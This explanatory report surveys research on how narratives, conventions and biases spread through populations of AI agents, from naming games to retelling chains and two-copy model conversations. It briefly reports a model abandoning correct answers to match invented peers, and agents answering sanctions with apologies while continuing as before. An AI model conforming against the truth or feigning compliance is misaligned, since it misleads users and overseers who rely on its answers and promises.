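# Shared narratives in populations of AI agents and their effect on individual behaviour

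## What a shared narrative is and how it could reach an agent

A shared narrative in a population of AI agents is an account of who the agents are, what happened to them or what matters, which several of them repeat and build on. It can be a running joke about a crashed server, a founding legend or the creed of a mock religion. Such narratives have appeared in simulated villages and on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. An agent that has taken in such a story may write and act differently afterwards, but it might have changed anyway. To tell whether the story caused the change, one has to know how one agent's text can get into another agent, which depends on how people build agents.

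### How another agent's text gets in

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. It keeps nothing between calls, so anything that influences its output must be in its parameters, the numbers set by training, or its context, the text it is given for that call. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and some form of memory, so that it can act as well as answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code around the model. The harness assembles the context, calls the model, carries out any command in the output, such as sending a message or editing a file, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

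So the same model can behave quite differently in two harnesses that show it different text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that complex agent behaviour rarely comes from the model alone, and that memory, tools, setting and other agents also contribute. Another agent's words can affect an agent only by entering its context or altering its parameters, which in practice leaves four routes for a shared narrative.

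The shortest route runs through the agent's current context. An agent opens a message board, the harness pastes the posts into the context, and the model's next output continues a text that includes them. This alone can be enough to change a model's answer. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and asked them again, this time below the same wrong answer from several invented participants who existed only as text. In many cases the model dropped its correct answer for theirs. The text does not have to be a message. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents can leave lasting written objects for others to find, one object contained a command for all beings to report to a certain square on the map, and another, soon afterwards, named two squares.

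When a task ends or the context runs out of space, the harness clears or shortens the context, and the posts in it are lost unless the agent has saved something. A narrative can still reach the agent through memory files, which hold text that the agent stores and reads again after its context is gone. That text may be the agent's own summary, without the thread that would have shown who first wrote the story and whether it was a joke.

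Some harnesses also let an agent edit its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context. If the agent copies a line there from another agent's post, the line lasts beyond the original conversation, and the agent reads it before every task among its own instructions.

Training is the slowest route. Text that agents publish can enter the training data for later models. A narrative learned from that text is stored in a model's parameters, where no one can find it by opening a file, and it could reach agents that never had any contact with the group.

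### Memory in a simulated village

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early design for an agent's memory. The study ran 25 agents for two days of game time in Smallville, a simulated village. All the agents used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is many generations behind the models of late 2026. Its context was too small to hold a character's whole past, so the harness had to choose which pieces to show the model at each moment. A story that the harness never chose could not influence that agent.

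Each agent began with one paragraph about its work and acquaintances. The harness then recorded the agent's perceptions in short, time-stamped sentences, such as "the refrigerator is empty", "Maria is studying for a chemistry test" and "two people are talking about a party". Before the agent acted, the harness scored these sentences on three criteria.

- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory, so that a memory left alone for a day keeps about 89 per cent of its value.
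- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is made. Cleaning a room got 2, asking a crush out on a date got 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The harness has both texts turned into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares their directions.

It then rescaled each count to run from 0 to 1 and added them up with equal weights:

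score = recency + importance + relevance

The system put as many of the top sentences into the context as would fit. Its formula favours dramatic news over everyday matters such as groceries. Retrieving a sentence also makes it count as recent again, so a story that comes up in one conversation is a little more likely to come up in the next. Park and colleagues did not test either effect on stories.

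The harness also had the model draw general conclusions from an agent's memories. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, it showed the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompted it for the three questions they could best answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and prompted the model for conclusions that cited the supporting memories. A conclusion, such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research", went back into the record as a "reflection", which could be retrieved later and used in further reflections. The model also drafted a plan for the day in five to eight blocks, then broke these down into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the harness prompted it to decide whether a new observation was a reason to depart from the plan. A remark at the grocer's could therefore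 affect an agent's movements through retrieval, reflection and planning, but it could also be left out at any of these stages.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, from five to seven on 14 February. They also gave her friend Maria a crush on a student, Klaus, and left the rest to the agents. Isabella invited those she met, and Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to come along. At the end, the researchers asked all 25 agents whether they knew of a party. Thirteen did, including Isabella, and for every yes the researchers found the conversation in the agent's memory that the news had come from. Of the twelve invited agents, five came. Three of the seven who stayed away said they had a conflict, including a painter who was busy with a coming show. The other four said they were interested in the party when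 asked, but had not planned to go.

Those four agents knew about the party, could tell others about it and spoke well of it, but it didn't change what they did that day. A researcher who counted only the agents that knew about the party or mentioned it would have grouped them with the five who attended.

The example is limited evidence about stories. An invitation is simpler than a narrative, since it specifies a place, a time and one definite act. Park and colleagues also planted it themselves. They reported no second run of the village without a party, so it is unknown how many of the five would have been in the cafe at that hour anyway (Maria was a regular). Van Duijn and colleagues describe newer memory designs in which the model itself selects what to write to an external store and what to fetch from it, including some in which developers train it to do so. Even in these designs, the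 model acts only on what reaches its context or its parameters.

### Narrative, convention, norm and persona

Words such as "culture" and "lore" tend to cover several different things, which an invented example helps to separate. Eight agents maintain a museum's catalogue and share a log. One night a faulty script deletes four hundred entries, and the agents restore them from a backup. Weeks later, the agents have a shared narrative about the event. In the log, they still call the deletion "the flood" and the restored entries "salvaged", and when a ninth agent joins, the others tell it how the eight recovered from it.

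The agents also write every date in the log with the year first. Day first would have worked just as well, but an agent that switched on its own would make its entries hard to find. The date format is a convention, a way of doing something that each member of a group follows because they expect the others to. This definition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his account, in which a convention solves a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if they do. Some other regularity would also have solved the problem, as with driving on the right or the left.

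*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single individual can have conventions with its own past and future selves. An agent that loses its context every evening and reads its notes every morning seems to be a literal case of this. A cataloguer working alone might have settled on year-first dates for its own later use, so a regular habit in an agent's files is not by itself evidence that other agents influenced it.

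A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and object to breaking. In the museum, no agent deletes an entry until another has approved, and the others complain in the log if one goes ahead alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from conventions by whether self-interest tempts people to break them. An agent in a hurry would gain by skipping the approval, but none would gain by breaking the convention on date formats, since the others could not search its entries. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a norm because they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed.

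One can leave open whether a language model "believes" or "expects" anything in this sense, because Anagnou and Salge define a norm by behaviour alone. Their definition has three conditions. The group's behaviour must show a regularity. The members must maintain it through their reactions, and each must act as if it cared about those reactions. Other groups in similar conditions must be able to end up with a different regularity. One could test the second condition in the museum by blocking the agents' complaints and seeing whether deletions without approval become common.

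Finally, a persona is the character a model displays, with its typical traits, values and manner. Suppose one of the eight agents also answers visitors' emails, and has started answering questions about opening hours in the voice of a solemn old keeper of salvaged things. The persona belongs to that one agent, and it shows in work that has nothing to do with the log. Something slightly similar happened to Isabella in Smallville. Other agents kept suggesting additions to her party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. By the end she was describing herself as very interested in literature, which was not part of her original character. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made it too agreeable.

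### Influence as a comparison

None of this yet shows that the flood story does anything. The influence of a shared narrative is the difference between what an agent does with it and what the same agent would have done without it. Models produce their outputs partly at random, so the comparison has to be between rates over many runs:

influence = (rate of the action with the narrative) − (rate without it)

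Suppose a museum agent, told to delete an entry, refuses in 70 of 100 runs when the flood stories are in its context, and in 65 of 100 when a plain incident report of the same length replaces them. The measured influence of the stories is five percentage points, a difference that chance alone would often produce in samples of this size. Replacing the stories with an empty log instead would measure the combined effect of the story and the news of the accident.

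This also limits what we can learn by watching a population. Anagnou and Salge note that an observer can measure only how much one agent's actions reveal about another's, whereas someone who intervenes can measure how changing one agent affects the other. If the experimenter removes the story from only one agent's context, the other seven still have it, and what they do because of it still reaches the eighth. Measuring the effect on one agent and the effect on the whole population therefore requires separate experiments.

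### Five premises

The claim that shared narratives shape the behaviour of individual agents packs together five premises:

1. The group itself produced the narrative.
2. The narrative survives retelling and the loss of memory.
3. It changes what agents write.
4. It changes what agents do.
5. The sharing is the cause of the change, and not a model, a prompt or an event that the agents have in common.

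Each can be false while the rest are true. For example, a story planted by a person, as Park and colleagues planted the idea of the party, may still spread, last and lead agents to act. A story may also come from outside the group in a less obvious way. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when agents converge on a norm, it is hard to tell whether the norm arose among them or was already in the text the model was trained on. Similarly, eight agents that produce a flood legend may be drawing on a much older one from that text.

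A story does not survive if it has real effects for an afternoon but is gone once the agents' contexts are cleared. It can also survive only in part, so that what persists is no longer the story the group was telling. For example, one Smallville agent, Tom, remembered that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was not sure that there was a party.

An agent's messages and posts may not match its actions, meaning the commands that a harness carries out, though a model produces both as text. An agent might refuse deletions because of the flood and never mention it. The opposite case, where an agent repeats the narrative but doesn't act on it, is probably more worrying, since a fluent model can easily take up a group's vocabulary. Anagnou and Salge point out that agents may answer a sanction with an apology and a promise, then carry on as before, so they want norms measured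 in actions. The Stanford entry on norms describes a similar mismatch in humans, citing Richard LaPiere's 1934 finding that widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States went together with tolerant behaviour in the encounters he witnessed.

The last premise can fail even when everything else looks right. Anagnou and Salge borrow an example from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same pool, the drought explains the behaviour and there is no norm. The museum's agents all run on one model, have the same system prompt and saw the same four hundred entries vanish. Each may have become careful about deletions independently for those reasons, while the legend developed alongside without affecting what they did. One test would be to give the incident report to eight agents that cannot read one another's messages and count how many become just as careful.

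## How a group settles on a convention that no member chose

A name is one of the simplest things a group of agents can share. It has no plot, it stays the same when an agent repeats it, and an experimenter can run the same group forty times to see whether it settles on the same name each time. So if researchers can trace any shared content to the group itself, rather than to what its members already had in common, a name should be the easiest case.

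### The naming game

The usual experiment is the naming game, a model of how a group agrees on its words. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008) frames the problem as how people establish the conventions of a language without a central coordinator. In the minimal version, each simulated agent keeps a list of words for one object. A speaker picks a word from its list. If the hearer has that word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

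Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a version of the game. A standard trial has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step a program picks two agents at random and shows each a prompt with the rules, ten letters in random order, and a record of that agent's last five interactions and its score. Each agent picks a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. No reward depends on agreement across the group. The prompt mentions only a "Player 2", so it does not reveal that there is a population or that the partner changes.

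A game with four agents and two letters, Q and M, illustrates the process. Ashery and colleagues found that after its first interaction, an agent almost always repeats its letter if it matched its partner's, and switches to its partner's letter if it did not. Suppose for now that all four agents follow this rule after every interaction.

| Pairing | Letters played | Points for each | Letters they will play next |
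|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | Q and M | −50 | M and Q |
| Agents 3 and 4 | M and M | +100 | M and M |
| Agents 1 and 3 | M and M | +100 | M and M |
| Agents 2 and 4 | Q and M | −50 | M and Q |

After four pairings, the game still has one Q and three Ms, as it did at the start. The Q has only moved from agent 1 to agent 2 and then to agent 4. Under the strict rule it would keep moving forever, because a mismatch just swaps two letters. Agreement has to come from exceptions, when an agent with a certain history departs from the rule.

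Groups running on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 population rounds, each made up of as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

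### A bias that shows only in company

Over many runs, some of the ten letters won much more often than others, even though any of them would have worked equally well. Which letters won most often depended on the model. Sometimes the cause was a preference that each agent had from the start. When offered the whole alphabet, agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly picked A, and the group settled on A. But on a list of ten letters without A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

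To find the source of the groups' bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference at its first choice, in 5,000 to 10,000 trials each, yet the groups tended to favour one letter. For Llama 3.1 70B, they then measured how an agent's choice depended on what was in its memory. The agent picked M 50.8 per cent of the time at the first choice and 48.7 per cent at the second, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. At the third choice, it picked M 56.3 per cent of the time.

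The tilt arises because the model responds differently to memories that are identical except that the two letters are swapped. Agent 2 in the table has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M. With that memory, Llama 3.1 picks M, the letter its partner just played, 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it picks Q, again its partner's last letter, only 45.1 per cent of the time. This pair of memories accounts for nearly four fifths of the tilt at the third choice.

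The researchers measured the memories of the other three agents as well, so one can work out how likely the small group is to agree. The chance that all four pick M the next time each is asked is

1.000 × 0.848 × 0.999 × 0.159 ≈ 0.13

With Q and M swapped throughout, the chance that all four pick Q is

0.996 × 0.451 × 0.989 × 0.064 ≈ 0.03

A majority of three for M is therefore almost five times as likely as the same majority for Q to become unanimous at the next step. Every gain for M also leads to more matches on M, and agents tend to repeat M after a match.

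It is unclear why the model responds differently to the two letters after two failures. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, does not seem to be the cause. In the supplement to the 2024 preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, the researchers repeated the test with two random strings on a version of Llama 3.1 without that tuning. The model had no initial preference between the strings, but a strong bias appeared at the second interaction.

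The agent that showed "no bias when tested alone" had an empty memory. When the researchers gave a lone agent a memory of two failures, it showed a clear bias. So the model already had the bias in how it responded to histories that an isolated agent would never accumulate.

In a follow-up by the same research group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured a model's choice for each of the 1,365 memories an agent can have with two words and a memory of five interactions. They then used the results to simulate whole populations without calling the model again. They tested four models on eleven pairs of meaningful words. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where individuals had none. Llama 3.1 on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six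 or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models made nearly identical first choices between "her" and "his", but groups running on QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

### Luck in small groups, bias in large ones

The effect of such a leaning depends on the size of the group. When simulated GPT-4o agents had to agree on one of two words, "White" or "African", the smallest groups that Flint and colleagues plotted settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs, and the largest did so every time. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

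Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, offers a mechanism, and also takes the reward out of the game. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took turns at naming a thing while a listener recorded the name, and nobody scored points. The groups agreed anyway. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability for every name, and a listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the name it hears:

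new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × name heard

A speaker that is evenly split between two names still has to say one of them. The listener treats that random choice as evidence and becomes a little more likely to pass the same name on. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population by chance alone. If agents could send each other their full probabilities instead, a perfectly even group would stay even.

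Now add a slight bias, h, which multiplies a speaker's odds of saying one name by e^h. The chance that this name wins is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = m × N × h / α

Here N is the number of agents and m is the number of names in each message. With a slight bias of h = 0.01, an evenly split speaker says "cat" 50.25 per cent of the time. If α = 0.2 and each message contains one name, Γ is 0.4 in a group of 8, and "cat" wins about 60 per cent of runs. In a group of 800, Γ is 40 and "cat" practically always wins. Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o showed much the same pattern, with groups of 8 ending on either "dog" or "cat" and groups of 800 consistently ending on "cat".

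This makes it awkward to say that a large group produced its convention. Anagnou and Salge count the naming-game convention as a norm under their behavioural definition, because agents can reward and punish one another and different runs end on different names. Above the group size at which the result becomes certain, every run ends on the same name, so Anagnou and Salge no longer count the convention as a norm. The agents still maintain it among themselves, but the model they run on determines which name wins.

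### How hard the majority pulls

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time, whereas *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) let each agent see everyone at once. The agents started evenly split between two options, which were meaningless letters such as k and z. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all its "friends" and the option each supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The study covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, in groups of up to 1,000.

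The researchers describe the state of a group by m, the number of supporters of the first option minus the number of supporters of the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent picks the first option was then close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number β, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. In a group of 50 that is split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 is then equally likely to choose either option, and one with β = 1 joins the majority 60 per cent of the time. With β = 3.75, a value that reproduces how fast GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed, an agent joins the majority 82 per cent of the time. The curve fitted nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went somewhat against small majorities. The same formula appears in a physics model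 of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest.

Below β = 1, a group hovers around an even split. Above it a majority forms, but unanimity takes more. Suppose that everyone already agrees. Each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents produces roughly N × e^(−2β) dissenters each time all of them have had a turn. That number drops below one when

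β > ½ log N

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive, by a longer route, from the size of random fluctuations. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

So a larger group needs a stronger pull, but for most models the pull weakened as the list of friends grew longer. Agreement becomes practically impossible once the pull is weaker than the group's size requires. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pull was still well above the required strength at 1,000 agents. In another run, 150 Llama 3 agents split up whenever they failed to agree, until the groups were small enough to stay together.

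The limit on group size rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. If that trend holds, current models should agree in much larger groups, but the study included no models later than mid-2024, and its timing of GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the agents can work together.

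Large groups fail to agree in one line of work and are certain to agree in the other, probably because the agents see different amounts of information. In the naming game, an agent sees its last five interactions however large the group is, whereas De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a list that grew with the group. An agent that reads one page of a busy message board is in some ways closer to one in the naming game.

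### Agreement that was there beforehand

The models' training data may also have included accounts of these experiments, in which case the agents may be reproducing published results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the naming-game prompt to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that a whole group would converge.

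Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered this criticism of their experiment. They found that models took the prompt to describe a game between two players. If every pair had kept the first letter it matched on, as the models recommended, the group would have stayed split among several letters. Recognising the game also doesn't let a model work out which letter should win. The reply seems convincing about the choice of letter and the collective bias, but less convincing about the fact that the group agrees at all, since a model that knows to repeat whatever works is already partway to agreement. Tanaka's groups, which had no payoffs to recognise, are better evidence on that point.

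A shared preference for one of the names is harder to rule out. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the game with twelve open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions, six of them within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the measure could detect one. In the five of those six with full records, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions, so they had nothing to negotiate.

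Every agent had seen the names in the same order, which Ashery and colleagues had avoided. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list for each agent, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, so some negotiation did take place. They still settled on the same name as before, and far faster than the minimal naming game, which needs a median of 2,076 interactions. Much of the agreement apparently existed in the models before any two agents interacted. The results were also fragile. Phi-3 formed no conventions when a persona was laid out as a table instead of a sentence.

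### From names to lore

Some of this should hold for stories too. A model can look neutral when tested with an empty context but show a bias once it has a history. This requires only that its output depends on its context, and a group produces histories that no tester would have thought to write. Shared preferences are also a problem for stories, and repeated runs can help expose them. If five separate museums, all staffed by the same model, each lose some entries and each invent a flood legend, the legend probably comes from the model. Five different legends would be better evidence that each group's own history mattered.

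Anagnou and Salge object that Ashery and colleagues supplied the stake themselves, so the outcome follows largely from the payoffs. But the agents in the other two experiments agreed on a label without any payoff. Those experiments cannot show whether a group would agree on one story. One name for a thing usually replaces another, whereas two accounts of the flood can both remain in the log, or an agent can merge them. A simple count of matches would not register either outcome.

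The majority formula can't be applied to stories unchanged, because it assumes that the options are interchangeable. When De Marzo and colleagues called the options "yes" and "no", the models favoured "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer held, even though the researchers kept swapping which option had which label. Stories differ in content much more than "yes" and "no" do, and agents seldom see a tally of who believes which story. The limits of 30, 80 or 1,000 agents therefore can't be used to estimate how many agents could share a legend. Groups telling stories may behave more like those that Flint and colleagues simulated, where the outcome varied with the words and the model.

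Agents can also copy a name exactly, while a story can change each time an agent retells it. In all of these games, all the agents do is say a name, so the games cannot show whether an agent that repeats a story also acts on it.

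## How stories change as agents retell them

When the museum's ninth agent tells a tenth about the flood, it might leave out the backup or turn four hundred lost entries into thousands. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described similar changes in people's retellings in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and later wrote it down from memory, the next did the same with that version, and so on. Researchers now call this design a transmission chain. Bartlett's British participants made a Native American tale shorter and more conventional, and turned its canoes into boats.

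Researchers in cultural evolution, who took up Bartlett's method, explain such changes with three ideas from biology. Agents tell different versions of a story (variation), some versions get retold more than others (selection), and each telling resembles the one it came from (inheritance). But people and language models rewrite a story as they pass it on, whereas cells copy genes very accurately. A version can therefore become common either because agents prefer it to the others they have heard or because they keep turning other versions into it. Preference can only have this effect in a group where several versions circulate, but rewriting can have it even when a single model retells its own output.

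### Copying the majority

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described several biases in what learners copy. A learner may favour a version because of its content, because of the prestige of whoever tells it, or because most others tell it. They called the last of these conformist bias.

Suppose that a share p of the agents tells the flood story with a heroic ending and the rest tell it with a sad one. Each newcomer listens to three agents at random. An unbiased newcomer who hears the heroic ending twice and the sad one once adopts the heroic ending two times in three. A conformist adopts it with a probability of (2 + D)/3, where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the bias. Averaging over every possible trio gives the new share:

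p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, this is

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624

The gain is small, but after eight such rounds more than 90 per cent of the agents tell the heroic ending. If the heroic ending had started at 40 per cent, the last bracket would have been negative and the sad ending would have taken over. Two groups of identical agents can therefore end up with different stories because of a small difference at the start.

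Agents can be much more likely to side with the majority when they see more than three others. Even with D = 1, only 64.8 per cent of newcomers who see three others would side with a 60 per cent majority. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, where each agent saw everyone's choice, GPT-4 Turbo agents did so 82 per cent of the time.

### Drifting towards an attractor

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people retelling a story rebuild it from what they understood and remembered, and that they tend to rebuild it in similar ways. Versions therefore drift towards certain forms, called attractors, whatever they looked like at the start.

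A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Let x be how dramatic a story is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let a be the attractor. If each retelling keeps 70 per cent of the distance to the attractor, then

next x = a + 0.7 × (x − a)

After five retellings, 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, of a story's original distance from the attractor remains. With an attractor at 4, a lurid legend that starts at 9 falls to 4.8, and a dry incident report that starts at 1 rises to 3.5. The two stories become more alike even though no agent in either chain has read anything from the other.

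In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a related result for learners who use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If each learner learns from the previous learner's output, the chain converges to the prior, which is what the learners were inclined to believe before they heard anything (summarised in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

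Say that agents are inclined to blame an old disaster on a flood with a probability of 0.7 and on a fire with 0.3. Each hears one vague clue from the agent before it, and the clue points to what that agent believed 80 per cent of the time. An agent whose clue points to a flood now believes in a flood with probability

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

and one whose clue points to a fire with probability 0.37. Each agent settles on one of the two disasters at these odds and passes on a clue of its own. If the first agent was certain of a fire, the chance that the next believes in a flood is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 48 per cent. It rises to 63 per cent after two retellings and 68 after three, and levels off at 70, the figure the agents began with. The original fire has left no trace.

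People behave somewhat like this. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which each participant learned how one quantity depended on another by seeing the previous participant's answers. Whatever the first person saw, the answers converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations. A weak bias can be enough to cause this kind of change. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains of adults who learned a small invented language from one another. The language's unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner was only slightly biased against it.

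### Language models in the telephone game

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) ran the best-known early retelling chains with a language model. They gave ChatGPT stories from earlier experiments on people, then had it summarise its own summaries. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that human chains tend to keep negative information better than positive, social better than non-social, and stereotypical better than surprising. ChatGPT showed many of the same biases.

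Such biases leave much of what happens to a story unexplained, even in people. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, the effects tested explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in what participants recalled. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also counted only what survived from the original story. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* counted additions too, and found that people made more of them than ChatGPT did. In some chains, people even switched to another character's point of view.

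Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran a wider study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They gave each text to six models from 2023 and 2024 with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran each chain five times.

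One of the comments was a furious message to a former friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. When GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the writer still broke off the friendship, but politely. When the model took inspiration from the message instead, the chain ended in an appeal for empathy and authentic connections. When it continued the message, the chain ended in a eulogy for a dear friend whose "laughter and light will always be a beacon of hope".

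To measure this pull, Perez and colleagues scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a chain's final score from its first:

final score = I + s × initial score

The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the score that the line maps to itself, and its strength is 1 − s. In the simple model above, five retellings give s = 0.17, a strength of 0.83 and a position of 4.

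Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity and difficulty had weaker ones. Length seemed to have the weakest, and texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 but longer with GPT-4o-mini. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. This matters for agents on a message board because they mostly reply to posts and add to them, and seldom paraphrase.

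A high strength shows only that the first text no longer predicts the last, which would also be true if chains ended at random scores. The line also assumes a single attractor. For both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores clustered around two separate values, so chains on the same model could end in different places.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed individual facts through longer chains of agents on a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 facts and phrases to track. They told each agent to share the important parts of the text it received with the next agent. After 100 steps, an average of about 50 words and 8.8 of the 26 items were left across 100 runs. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

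The city's name survived in every run, and the vote count survived in 30 per cent of them. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within a few steps. For example, a critic's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could lose "likely" and become a claim that it would increase. If the museum's agents behaved the same way, they would still mention "the flood" after dropping the remark that a faulty script was probably to blame. The rate of loss may not be the same, though, because an agent told to pass on the important parts will cut more than one that tells a legend for its own sake.

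In the same study, texts converged on one level of certainty as they were retold. Ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely sure, with certainty scores from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10. After 100 steps, they all scored about 4.4. Five posts about a change of job, written to range from flat to ecstatic, all became less emotional but ended at different levels. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most ecstatic post fell from 6.8 to 3.7, the moderately emotional one from 4.0 to 3.2, and the one in between from 5.1 to 1.5.

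Some attractors are exact sentences. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had small models rephrase a sentence 50 times. When a model always picked its most probable next word, it usually fell into a short loop. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start" until the run ended. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same sentence, came to alternate between a version in which a story commences and one in which a narrative begins. When word choice was partly random, as it is in most real use, the chains produced many more different sentences before repeating one. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, but individual sentences within them did.

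A chain can also run through training, when a new model learns from an older one's text. Guo and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. A score for how systematically the structure of a sentence matched its meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score held up only when the researchers kept the 70 per cent of passages that another model rated best on tasks such as answering questions from them, and not when they kept a random 70 per cent. If stories behave similarly, an incident report that agents have to use in their work should drift less than a legend they tell for its own sake.

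### Two copies of one model in conversation

In a transmission chain, each agent sees only the latest version of a story, whereas two agents in a conversation see everything said so far and each continues what the other wrote. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model, Anthropic (2025) connected two copies of the model with an instruction such as "You have complete freedom" and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

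In at least nine out of ten conversations, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" came up about 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

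The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or a role in those tests, sometimes a harmful one. But when the two copies could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks but not reached the spiritual part. How far the model drifted therefore also depended on the harness.

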